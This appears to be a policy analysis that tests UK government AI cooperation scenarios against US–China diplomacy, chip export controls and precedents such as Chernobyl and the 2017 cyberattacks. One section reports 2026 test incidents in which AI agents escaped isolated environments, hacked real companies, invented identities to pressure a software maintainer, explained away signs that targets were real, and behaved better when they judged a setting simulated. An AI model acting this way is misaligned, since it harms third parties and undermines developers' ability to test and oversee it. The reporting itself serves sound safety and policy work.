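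Suppose the preferred future for 2030 is that the G20 countries report serious AI incidents to each other and accept outside checks on their leading developers. For that to happen, inspectors would need to be running trial checks by about 2029, governments would need to agree in 2028 on which systems to cover, and leaders would need to endorse the principle during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Before that, AISI would have to publish standards that other governments find workable.

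Britain controls the last of those steps and much of the agenda for 2027. It can also start by letting outside experts examine how British developers and departments manage their systems, so that it doesn't ask other countries to do something it has refused to do itself. It does not control whether the United States or China endorses the principle, and every later step depends on that. A realistic plan would therefore set a date for Britain to go ahead with the domestic AI law if the G20 has not agreed by then.

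## Rivalry, conflict and the speed of AI progress

When the Government Office for Science gave a world a high or low cooperation score, it usually gave some reason for it. Four reasons recur across its two sets of scenarios:

- Advanced AI sets off a race between states.
- Slower AI progress makes agreement easier.
- War and broken supply chains make agreement harder.
- Cooperation on one issue, such as climate change, spreads to others.

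Planners can now compare these assumptions with events from 2023 to December 2026. A few matches prove little, because almost any assumption fits some events. A more useful test is to work out what governments would have done if the assumption were false, and then check whether they did it.

The cooperation score isn't useful here because a war lowers it by definition. The agreements governments made with each other about AI and the AI goods they stopped each other from buying are narrower, better measures. The United States and China matter most on both, and in 2023 the office singled out their relationship as particularly important.

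### What the United States and China did

The main American tool is export control, which requires companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods abroad. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. It has changed the rules repeatedly since, sometimes in China's favour.

| Period | Talks and agreements | Controls on trade |
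|---|---|---|
| October to November 2023 | Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agree to hold government talks on AI | The US extends its controls to weaker chips and to more countries |
| 2024 | Officials discuss AI in Geneva in May; in November Biden and Xi state that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons | In December the US adds advanced memory chips, and China stops sales to the US of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use |
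| January to September 2025 | Trade talks, without a separate AI dialogue | The US issues and then withdraws a worldwide system of chip limits; it halts sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, and later lets them resume |
| October to December 2025 | President Donald Trump and Xi agree a one-year trade truce | China suspends new controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics; Trump says Nvidia may sell China its stronger H200 chip |
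| September 2026 | Trump and Xi agree on an AI dialogue and a safety channel | |
| November 2026 | Xi calls for cooperation on AI safety, and Trump rejects global regulation | The US restricts chips for data centres in other countries |

The Geneva meeting produced no joint statement, and no second round followed before Biden left office. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, while Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. The nuclear statement six months later was more specific. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, the military decision where a mistake would matter most, but neither government offered a way to check the other's systems.

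The agreement of September 2026 went further on AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the two leaders agreed on the channel while military and trade talks continued. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, which requires no concession from either side. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes the dialogue as covering both the risks and the benefits of AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

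This is close to the invented world in which the two powers agree to little beyond warning each other about AI accidents. Such a channel could save hours in an emergency, but it would not oblige either government to limit its AI and would leave the world in the lower or middle part of GO-Science's scale.

Seven weeks later the Commerce Department tightened its controls again. The new rule restricts sales of AI chips to data centres that third parties run in countries under an American arms embargo, and it requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains that Chinese companies that could not legally buy Nvidia's best processors had been able to rent time on them in other countries. Three days after the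 rule came out, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) showed that Trump and Xi remained far apart on anything wider than their own dialogue.

### A race set off by advanced AI

The experts paired high capability with low cooperation because they expected an arms race. In 2026 GO-Science qualified this, adding that highly capable systems "could also mobilise cooperation". Both can be true, so planners need to know when AI progress would lead to an arms race and when it would encourage cooperation.

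The damage happens differently across the low-cooperation scenarios. In Take-Off, it comes from military rivalry. No government is willing to risk falling behind, so each one hurries AI into critical systems and dismisses warnings about safety. It is also hard to tell who launched an automated attack, so a government may retaliate against the wrong country. Adversaries are developing swarms of armed drones that coordinate without people, and alliances built around AI have multiplied.

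In AI Disrupts the Workforce, states race for economic advantage with fairly narrow systems. Those systems are capable partly because states and firms were already competing.

In Transformation Economy, some countries adopt advanced AI much faster than others, which causes large and sudden shifts in economic power. The scenario hardly involves a race between states. Its low score comes from unequal gains, which could persist even if all governments were on friendly terms.

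A simple model shows why greater AI capability could either encourage or discourage military cooperation. Suppose two states agree to hold back on dangerous AI. Each gains S, the value of avoiding a disaster, as long as both keep to the deal. A state that secretly races ahead gains L, the value of the lead, but gives up S. Each state will therefore keep to the deal if S is greater than L.

Now let inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, and suppose that being caught wipes out the lead. Cheating is then worth (1 − p) × L on average, and the agreement holds if

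S > (1 − p) × L.

If safety is worth 3 (S) and a lead is worth 5 (L), an agreement without inspections fails. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the expected value of cheating falls to 2.5, less than S, and the agreement holds. More capable AI raises L, because a lead brings more power, but it also raises S, because an accident would do more damage. Cooperation becomes harder only if L grows faster than S or cheating becomes easier to hide. Take-Off assumes an enormous L and leaders who underestimate S because the leading system hides its faults from them.

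The model is crude because real governments can't put numbers on S and L, and they may disagree about both. It also leaves out fear. A state that would prefer to keep its promise may race because it expects the other side to cheat. Even so, the model shows why forecasting AI capability isn't enough to forecast cooperation.

The events do not fit easily with a simple version of the race assumption. AI improved very quickly throughout the period. GO-Science cites measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, of the longest software task that a leading system completes about half the time. The figure rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. If rising capability steadily reduced cooperation, talks should have declined and controls should have tightened every year. Instead, the United States loosened its chip controls twice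 in the second half of 2025, and the two governments reached their most substantial agreement on AI in 2026, when the systems were most capable.

AI progress does seem to have moved AI up the two governments' agenda. Otherwise, they would probably have treated chips like any other disputed product, and they would not have created a separate dialogue about AI. But how leaders responded depended on other things.

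One of those things was the existing rivalry. The Commerce Department introduced its controls in October 2022, almost two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. American officials were acting on what they expected AI to do for China's armed forces, and on a wider distrust that had been growing for years. This sequence fits the order of events in AI Disrupts the Workforce better than the order in the experts' coherence judgement.

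A country's position in the race also affects its interest in cooperation. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan that aimed at American dominance, and GO-Science describes a shift in American policy from prioritising safety towards growth and global leadership. Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. China is behind in chips, so it has more to gain from rules that would restrain the leader. Xi's appeals for cooperation are therefore fairly weak evidence of what China would accept if it were ahead.

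The loosening of the controls can be read in two ways. A government convinced that it was in a decisive race would not normally sell its rival better chips, and the United States was to receive a quarter of the revenue from the H200 sales, which suggests that money was a factor. But supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers who rely on American chips will put less effort into replacing them, which would make selling chips a way of racing. The table of controls does not show which motive led to the change.

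The latest tightening also had a more immediate cause than a leap in AI. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the November rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. CBS News (2026) makes the same connection in *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Long-standing worries about China explain why officials wanted such a rule, but the scandal seems to explain why they issued it in November, timing that a scenario based only on AI capability would have missed.

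### Slower progress and easier agreement

The Government Office for Science hoped that the slowdown in its AI Disappoints scenario could make international agreement easier, but warned that governments could also lose interest in reaching one. Agreement could become easier mostly because negotiators would have more time. Regulators struggle to write rules for systems that change every few months, and international negotiators take even longer.

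In the model above, slower progress lowers both L and S. A lead is worth less, so cheating is less attractive, but the danger also looks smaller, so an agreement is less valuable. The model therefore supports the warning in AI Disappoints as much as the hope.

The AI Disappoints story attributes cooperation to climate change and harm from AI, not to the slowdown. The idea that slower progress helps cooperation appears in the office's notes for policymakers. A reader could reasonably give the story the same cooperation score if it left out the slowdown but kept the other two pressures.

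Slow Burn relies on strong defences instead. AI helps defenders find and repair weaknesses, and new software contains far fewer flaws, so governments suffer less damage from hackers and have less reason to retaliate. This outcome depends on defence keeping up with attack, which slower AI progress does not guarantee.

Open Frontier shows this clearly because its AI has the same capability score as Slow Burn's, the lowest on the scale. In Open Frontier, attackers generally outpace defenders, and cooperation scores 2, compared with 3 in Slow Burn. The conflict in East Asia damaged both AI progress and cooperation, but a planner who saw only the scores might think that slow progress had failed to help cooperation.

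GO-Science also thinks a slowdown could worsen rivalry. In Slow Burn, the American lead may be shrinking by 2030 because competition has moved from scientific breakthroughs to price and industrial scale, where China is strong. Looking towards 2040, it thinks slower progress makes China more likely to overtake the United States. A country that thinks it is losing its lead may tighten controls while it still can.

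None of this has been tested, because AI progress did not slow. The 2023 team imagined an "AI bust" in 2025, in which accuracy problems delayed several prominent systems, investors pulled out and many start-ups collapsed, but this did not happen.

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5 per cent on 5 November, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Investors were worried about financing, returns on spending and American politics, but AI models kept improving. The fall is easily mistaken for a sign of the Slow Burn scenario, which combines a market correction in 2028 with a slowdown in AI. Officials who want to know whether that scenario is happening should watch what AI systems can do, and treat share prices as information about investors.

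A few years of nearly flat progress in which governments came no closer to agreement, or lost interest, would count against the assumption. The closest example is the period before 2022, when AI was much weaker and most governments had plenty of time. States began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014. By 2019 they had agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles, but they still had no treaty when GO-Science began its work in 2023. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics also dates from this period.

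Governments therefore found it easy to agree on general principles but hard to agree on limits to their own weapons, even without much time pressure. This is only weak evidence against the assumption. AI was improving in those years too, and few leaders yet saw it as a source of strategic advantage, so they may have lacked the motive to negotiate seriously.

Agreement could also come first and then slow AI progress. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Companies, not states, would coordinate under this proposal. They would also face the problem in the model, since a laboratory that quietly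 ignored a limit would gain a lead over those that kept to it.

### War and broken supply chains

In 2023 the Government Office for Science judged that more conflict generally makes it harder for states to cooperate on AI, partly through its effects on trade. Chip components cross continents several times before anyone can use the finished product, and a war near one key factory could affect every country. In 2026 it supported the same assumption with the Global Peace Index, a yearly measure of how peaceful countries are, which has declined almost every year since 2014.

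Several wars provided opportunities to test this. Russia's invasion of Ukraine continued. Civil war began in Sudan in April 2023, and the war in Gaza followed Hamas's attack on Israel that October. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and Israel and Iran for twelve days the following month. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

AI diplomacy continued through all of these conflicts. The Bletchley summit opened less than four weeks after the Hamas attack, and Israel and Ukraine each signed its declaration while at war. India hosted the fourth summit nine months after fighting Pakistan. Trump and Xi agreed to their AI dialogue about seven months after the Iran war began, although China had been the main buyer of Iranian oil.

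Distant wars did not stop governments from meeting about AI. The number of countries signing a summit text rose from 28 in 2023 to 86 in 2026. If war anywhere reduced cooperation on AI, that number should have fallen. The growth doesn't show that governments trusted each other more, because part of it reflects weaker commitments, which are easier to sign.

Russia did not sign the Bletchley Declaration, and Western governments had cut most of their technological ties with it after its invasion of Ukraine. Because Russia has no leading AI developer, its absence did little harm to the talks. A similar rupture between the United States and China would remove the two states whose agreement matters most.

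A dispute can break off talks between the United States and China without any fighting. In July 2024 China suspended formal talks between officials on nuclear arms control, in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later, the two presidents still agreed on one narrow point in their statement on nuclear weapons and AI.

The supply-chain part of the assumption proved wrong, because the conflict that cuts off advanced chips in Unpredictable Advanced AI did not happen in 2025. Governments instead restricted supplies themselves because of existing rivalries. In October 2025, for example, China blocked exports from the Chinese factory of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, after the Dutch government took control of the company. Carmakers in several countries ran short of simple chips. Poor relations caused this shortage, whereas the 2023 scenario starts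 with a shortage and ends with poor relations.

Shortages can also bring governments back to negotiations. China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 threatened factories around the world, and within weeks Trump and Xi had agreed to suspend them along with some American restrictions. Each side could hurt the other, so both had reason to stop. This fits the warning in AI Disrupts the Workforce that moving chip production to the West leaves the blocs less reliant on each other.

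It is too early to say whether that warning is right, because little production has moved. In 2023 the Government Office for Science put Taiwan's share of capacity for the most advanced chips at 92 per cent. It also reproduced an industry projection that the American share of all chipmaking capacity would fall from 37 per cent in 1990 to 10 per cent in 2030. Since then, American subsidies of more than $50 billion have helped pay for new factories, and Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, has started producing fairly advanced chips in Arizona.

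The 2026 report still puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips at more than 90 per cent, but GO-Science took that figure from a 2023 article, so it can't show whether the share has changed since. An official watching for the danger in AI Disrupts the Workforce would need an up-to-date figure every year.

The most serious version of the assumption, a war over Taiwan, would both cut the supply of chips and set the United States against China. The wars of 2023 to 2026 are a poor guide to what would follow. They support a narrower claim than GO-Science's, that conflict damages cooperation between the states involved.

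### Cooperation that spreads from one issue to another

The 2023 report cites the institutions that followed the Second World War as a historical example of cooperation that spreads, and the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty that 196 parties signed, as a recent one. The Government Office for Science asked whether leaders facing worse effects from climate change would "regroup" and whether this would carry over to AI. In the AI Disappoints scenario, it does so at least in part.

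The institutions of the 1940s did reinforce each other, but they also had a common origin. The same victorious allies, led by an unusually dominant United States, designed most of them within a few years. Those conditions could have produced several agreements even if none had encouraged the others. Today there is no comparable dominance or shared victory.

The spread of cooperation also had limits. The Soviet Union joined the United Nations but never ratified the Bretton Woods agreements on money and finance. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, with inspectors and penalties. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working. So in the years the office uses as its example, the two main rivals failed to agree on the technology with the greatest military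 value. Anyone who expects cooperation to spread to advanced AI needs to explain why AI would be more like trade than atomic energy.

If cooperation on climate increases cooperation on AI, the recent American withdrawals from climate agreements should have reduced American cooperation on AI. The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020 and rejoined in early 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, which took effect a year later, and in January 2026 he also ordered the country out of the UN convention underlying the agreement.

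In 2025 the United States seemed to be retreating from cooperation on climate and AI together. Three weeks after Trump ordered withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement, it refused to sign the statement at the Paris AI summit. In 2026 its policies on the two issues diverged. The withdrawal took effect on 27 January, and within four weeks the United States had signed the New Delhi Declaration on AI. By September it had an AI dialogue with China. It did not change its climate policy to do either.

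The strongest evidence on the other side comes from November 2023. On the 14th the United States and China jointly published the Sunnylands Statement on climate cooperation. The next day Biden and Xi agreed to talks on AI and restored contact between their armed forces. The work on climate may have helped. But relations had collapsed that February, when the Americans shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed their territory, and by the autumn both governments wanted to repair them. That wish would explain all three agreements without any of them causing the others.

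Disputes have spread from one issue to another. In August 2022 China suspended climate talks with the United States to punish it for a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker of the House of Representatives. The two governments had many quarrels over Taiwan but few direct ones over climate. AI talks could become a bargaining tool, as the climate talks did.

These events suggest that cooperation between the United States and China on separate issues tends to rise and fall with their overall relations, which is a more modest claim than the one in the 2023 report. The AI channel of September 2026 came alongside trade and military talks, as the Biden–Xi agreement on AI had in 2023. Countries outside that rivalry may behave differently. Most of them stayed in the Paris Agreement while also taking part in the AI summits, so the American case can't show how climate and AI cooperation are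 linked elsewhere.

GO-Science left climate out of the 2026 axis, which fits events since 2023, at least for the two leading powers. The omission also means that the axis doesn't prompt British officials to consider what other issues are being negotiated alongside AI. An AI agreement at the G20 in 2027 will probably depend more on American and Chinese trade policy, and on calm around Taiwan, than on the next round of climate talks.

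## Harm from AI as a spur or a brake

Both sets of UK scenarios also vary in how harm from AI affects cooperation. In some scenarios, accidents and crimes bring governments together, while in others similar events leave governments too busy to negotiate or set blocs of states against each other. GO-Science recorded both possibilities in the evidence for its 2026 axes, judging that weak cooperation would probably make AI less secure but also that "low levels of security could mobilise cooperation". In 2023 the experts had linked less safe AI only with low cooperation.

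### Similar harm in different worlds

Harm spurs cooperation most clearly in Augmented Growth. Some years before 2030, malfunctions and malicious use alarm governments into agreeing on standards and push developers to make AI safer. The effect is weaker in AI Disappoints, where criminals use AI against vulnerable people, several cases get wide publicity, and the public asks for better regulation. By the late 2020s some of the damage is serious enough for governments to act on, but the worsening climate is also making them more willing to cooperate.

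In the AI "Wild West" scenario, harm slows international cooperation because fraud, identity theft and political interference take up the time officials would need to negotiate a long-term agreement. Some states that would have to sign also benefit from AI-enabled espionage.

The harm is more violent in the Government Office for Science's scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI. New AI agents cause accidents when they take over other people's computers to finish a task, and attackers use them against public services. By 2030 intelligence services know of terrorist groups using the tools to develop biological weapons. That threat should give every government a reason to cooperate. But the agents also give states new military and cyber capabilities, which lead to incidents and conflicts between blocs.

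In Take-Off, there is hardly any warning of the most dangerous AI. Because incidents look isolated, repairs seem to work, and leaders have no single shocking event to react to, the harm goes unrecognised and can't spur cooperation.

Timing may explain part of the difference between these worlds, because the scores describe only 2030. By then, governments in Augmented Growth have had time to respond to the incidents, whereas in Unpredictable Advanced AI the crucial breakthrough came only in the late 2020s. With a few more years, governments there might have reached an agreement too.

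### Conditions that could reconcile them

GO-Science does not explain why harm from AI unites states in one scenario and divides them in another. The five conditions below are an interpretation of the scenarios, which GO-Science did not write to answer this question.

| Condition | Augmented Growth | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident or attack | Both | Misuse and inaccurate systems | Mostly attacks, by criminals and states | Both |
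| Can victims identify the source? | Not stated | Not stated | Sometimes, but culprits abroad escape punishment | Not stated, though anyone can run the agents |
| One visible event or many small ones | Several dangerous incidents | A few well-publicised cases | A flood of small cases | A rapid series, growing more severe |
| Do rivals feel equally exposed? | Not stated | Not stated | No, because some states gain | Probably not, because blocs gain new weapons |
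| Do authorities have capacity left? | Yes | Yes | Very little | Very little |

The texts best support the conditions about number and capacity. Where harm helps cooperation, governments face a few serious cases. In the Wild West scenario, no single fraud is important enough to bring ministers to a summit, and together the frauds take up the time of the officials who would prepare one.

The difference between accidents and attacks is less clear-cut, because malicious use helps bring states together in the Augmented Growth scenario. Who the attacker is probably matters more. States can unite against criminals and terrorists, but a state that suspects a rival of ordering an attack has to negotiate with that rival.

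The model of an agreement between two states, which holds if safety (S) is worth more than a secret lead (L) after allowing for the chance of being caught (p), shows why this could matter. Suppose S is 3, L is 5 and p is 0.2. Cheating is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, so the agreement fails. Three kinds of harm would then have different effects:

- An accident frightens both governments and raises S to 4.5. The agreement now holds.
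- An attack raises S to 4.5 as well, but it also shows generals what a lead can do, and L rises to 7. Cheating is worth 5.6 and the agreement fails.
- An accident raises S to 4.5, but nobody can trace it. If governments conclude that they could not trace a broken promise either, p falls to 0, cheating is worth 5 and the agreement fails.

The numbers are invented, and an attack could raise S by more than it raises L. Still, the model gives officials a reason to look at what governments learn from an incident about the advantages of AI as well as its dangers.

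A government that expects only its rival to suffer has little to gain from a deal. In *Global Trends 2040*, famine spurs cooperation partly because it hurts both China and the richer Western countries.

### Nuclear accidents and cyberattacks

Two nuclear accidents offer a fairly clean comparison. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, but little radiation escaped. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published non-binding guidelines on emergency help in 1984 and on warning neighbouring countries in 1985.

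On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded. The Soviet government made no public announcement until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away had detected the radiation. Government experts drafted two conventions that summer, and members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion. One requires a state to warn others promptly about an accident whose radiation could significantly affect them. The other sets out how states ask for and provide help. The United States and the Soviet Union signed both, although they were Cold War rivals.

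Chernobyl met all five conditions. It was an accident, and investigators could trace the radiation to one plant. Everyone could see that it had happened, the radiation crossed borders regardless of alliances, and foreign ministries still had the capacity to negotiate. Three Mile Island also met most of the conditions, but it did little harm to other countries, which may be why seven years of work produced only guidelines.

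The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of harm. The 1986 drafters could start from the guidelines and meet at the IAEA. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, also had reasons to look open after two days of silence. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. The nearest thing is the network of public testing institutes, and China is not part of it.

The conventions also did not limit anyone's reactors, and they let states choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. A treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants followed only in 1994, and it relies on governments reviewing each other's reports and has no penalties. Chernobyl is therefore good evidence that one shared accident can quickly produce a duty to warn, but much weaker evidence that it can produce limits on a technology.

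The cyberattacks of 2017 led to far less agreement. In May, malicious software called WannaCry locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. In June, another program, NotPetya, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused damage that the White House estimated at more than $10 billion. Britain and the United States eventually blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian armed forces for NotPetya. The North Korean and Russian governments denied responsibility.

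Between the two attacks, a United Nations group of government experts failed to agree on a report about how states should behave in cyberspace. They disagreed about how international law applies, including the right of self-defence, and WannaCry had not made them more willing to compromise. UN talks reached agreement in 2021, but mostly by reaffirming voluntary norms from 2015.

Here the harm was large and visible, but the alleged attackers were states that would have had to sign any deal. The UN's cybercrime treaty of December 2024 supports this explanation. Russia had proposed it, and Western governments eventually accepted a text that covers help between police forces, not attacks by governments. Rivals could agree to act against criminals, though even that took more than seven years after WannaCry.

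### The AI incidents of 2026

AI provided a test soon after GO-Science published its second set of scenarios. The first event of the year came in April 2026, when Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, decided as a precaution not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its gain in finding them was unclear. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, access to a later model, Mythos 5, came through the same invitation-only programme, Project Glasswing.

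From July, developers disclosed real intrusions. All happened during security tests, in which a model tries to break into a practice target so that researchers can measure its abilities.

| Disclosed in 2026 | Who ran or commissioned the tests | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Models escaped an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
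| 30 July and September | Anthropic | Claude models entered outside organisations' systems in four incidents |
| 4 August | The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) | Agents acted against real people and organisations on the open internet |
| August | Meta | A model entered another company's systems |
| September | Google | Gemini entered the systems of three companies |

CNN reported the Meta case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported the Google case in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

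OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs, six of which led to a break-in. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

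In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. But by September it had found that Claude tended to explain away evidence that its targets were real and to pursue its task recklessly. It called both tendencies misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intends. Its first search had also missed a January incident, which was found in August while staff were collecting transcripts for an independent review by the research organisation METR. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

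AISI's own incident came to light six weeks after GO-Science published its 2026 scenarios, which AISI had helped to write. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

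The two failure rates are not comparable because the circumstances differed. AISI had intentionally given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also points out. In most of Anthropic's runs, Claude may have had no opportunity to reach a real system.

AISI published a further account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on 23 October, which examines why Mythos 5 attempted the attack. Anthropic had already replayed one of its own incidents involving Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of doing harm but attacked anyway, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for two newer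 Claude models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real situations.

These events only partly meet the conditions under which harm spurs cooperation. Nobody had ordered an attack on the real victims, the damage was small, and governments had plenty of capacity left. But Anthropic revised its first explanation after about six weeks. If a Chinese model had entered a British hospital's network, and Beijing had called it a technical fault and then revised its account, British officials would have found it hard to tell an accident from a deliberate operation. All the developers in these cases are American, and the government tester belongs to an ally, so states had little reason to blame each other. The incidents are therefore a better test of whether harm spurs cooperation than of whether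 it hinders it.

### What governments did next

Few government responses cite the incidents directly, and the clearest come from AISI itself. On 28 July it stopped the related tests, isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert and cut off internal access to its most capable models. In its August report it committed to restricting internet access, monitoring tests as they run and checking that each task has a permitted solution. It also planned an outside review by METR. These reforms are useful, but they concern how one British body runs its tests and do not require another state's agreement.

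Other governments' reactions are harder to link to the disclosures. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the disclosures had "rattled policymakers" and raised questions about liability, disclosure rules and how companies contain their models. Several later measures touched on the same subjects.

| Date in 2026 | Government action | Link to the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July to 4 August | AISI halts tests, discloses the incident and changes its procedures | Direct |
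| September | A UK parliamentary committee calls for an AI bill | Followed them; no established link |
| September | The United States and China agree an AI dialogue and a safety channel | Followed them; plausible link |
| 23 October | AISI publishes its analysis of the agent's behaviour | Direct |
| 30 November | Britain proposes the Manchester Compact, which includes incident reporting | Followed them; Burnham's stated reason for urgency was self-improving AI |

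The American–Chinese channel is the best candidate for a Chernobyl effect, in which harm spurs cooperation, because it opened roughly two months after the first disclosures and covers AI incidents. But the two governments had agreed in 2023 to hold AI talks, long before any of these events, and their cooperation on AI has tended to follow their wider relations. The incidents may have influenced what they agreed to discuss more than whether they talked.

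AISI's report refers to two other measures, a joint call for action by the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies and guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Both already existed when AISI published the report on 4 August, so neither can be a response to its disclosure. They are better read as evidence that growing hacking ability can bring close allies together even before it does much damage.

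Some of the most direct calls for international cooperation came from outside government. In its September assessment, Anthropic supported a coordinated and verifiable approach to the pace of AI development, so that safety research could keep up. University of Surrey's *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained* welcomed the idea but doubted that one company could apply it alone, and suggested independent scrutiny of training as a condition. Anthropic's proposal immediately after the AISI disclosure had been narrower, with Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoting its call for a broader conversation about how to evaluate AI agents safely.

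The record so far suggests that harm from AI has been a modest spur to cooperation. The incidents changed testing practice within days and may have made incident reporting a more natural subject for diplomacy, but governments have not agreed any limits on AI in response. Roughly the same was true in the first years after Chernobyl, although that accident did vastly more damage and led to binding duties in five months.

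An agreement to report AI incidents would also have to deal with incidents that go unnoticed, a difficulty that the drafters of 1986 did not face. Radiation set off alarms in Sweden whether or not Moscow admitted the accident, but two of Anthropic's three victims noticed nothing, and the company's first search overlooked a fourth incident. A duty to report would achieve little unless developers also had to search their records and someone outside the company could check how well they had searched.

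## Open models, company power and rival blocs

An AI company can search its records for incidents only while people use its models on its own computers. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody holds a full record of what it does, and a government cannot shut it down by giving an order to one company. The UK's 2023 scenarios therefore assumed that cooperation depends partly on who holds the technology, and that states would agree on rules more easily if a few developers controlled access to AI. They also assumed that democracies and authoritarian states would build AI for different purposes and want different rules for it.

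### Controlled access and common rules

The experts expected open access to make cooperation difficult. They also thought states might agree on regulations more easily if systems were "already relatively controlled", according to the Government Office for Science. A government can license, inspect or fine a handful of companies, but not everyone who has a copy of an open model.

By 2026 GO-Science still listed open access alongside lower cooperation, but it no longer listed concentrated access alongside higher cooperation. Its reason for the remaining pairing is weak. If AI needs less computing power and data, open developers can compete nearer the frontier. That explains how open models catch up, but not why states would then cooperate less. GO-Science gives a better reason elsewhere in the report, arguing that the spread of open models reduces central control and undermines governance standards.

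The 2026 scores don't fit either version of the assumption. Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the two least open worlds, both score 1 for cooperation, and Open Frontier, the most open, scores 2. The two in between, Slow Burn and Augmented Growth, score 3 and 5. Cooperation is therefore highest where access is neither very open nor very concentrated, a pattern that a straight-line correlation hides. Officials chose the scores, so the pattern shows only what they found plausible.

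### Company power

In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, states make slow progress on global regulation, and some people see the power of the big companies as a barrier to it. This happens even though the scenario should fit the experts' argument, since one company runs the most capable system, keeps its workings private and sells access to it, while start-ups and open-source developers are far behind.

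GO-Science doesn't explain how the barrier works. One plausible mechanism is that the company knows far more about its system than any regulator and can choose what to reveal. Another is that a government relying on a company for growth and defence will hesitate to sign a treaty the company dislikes. The 2023 report's wildcards include an extreme version, "Technocratic societies", in which states have come to rely so heavily on AI that technology companies can influence world events at least as effectively as governments.

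Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations is a small real example of company power. It probably reduced the danger from the model's hacking ability for a while, and it required no agreement between states, which supports the case for controlled access. But a private American company also decided which organisations, including those in other countries, could use the model to repair their software.

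Transformation Economy is the most concentrated 2026 world, with two dominant American companies and open-weight models about 18 months behind. It still has the lowest possible cooperation score, so controlled access is not enough to make states cooperate there.

### How far the two views can be reconciled

Control makes rules easier to enforce, but concentration can make the country that holds the technology less willing to accept them. Separating these two effects resolves part of the conflict.

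Both effects appear in the two-state agreement model, which has values for safety (S), a secret lead (L) and the chance of being caught (p). The numbers below are again invented.

| World | S | p | L | Value of cheating | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few closed developers | 3 | 0.6 | 10 | 4 | No |
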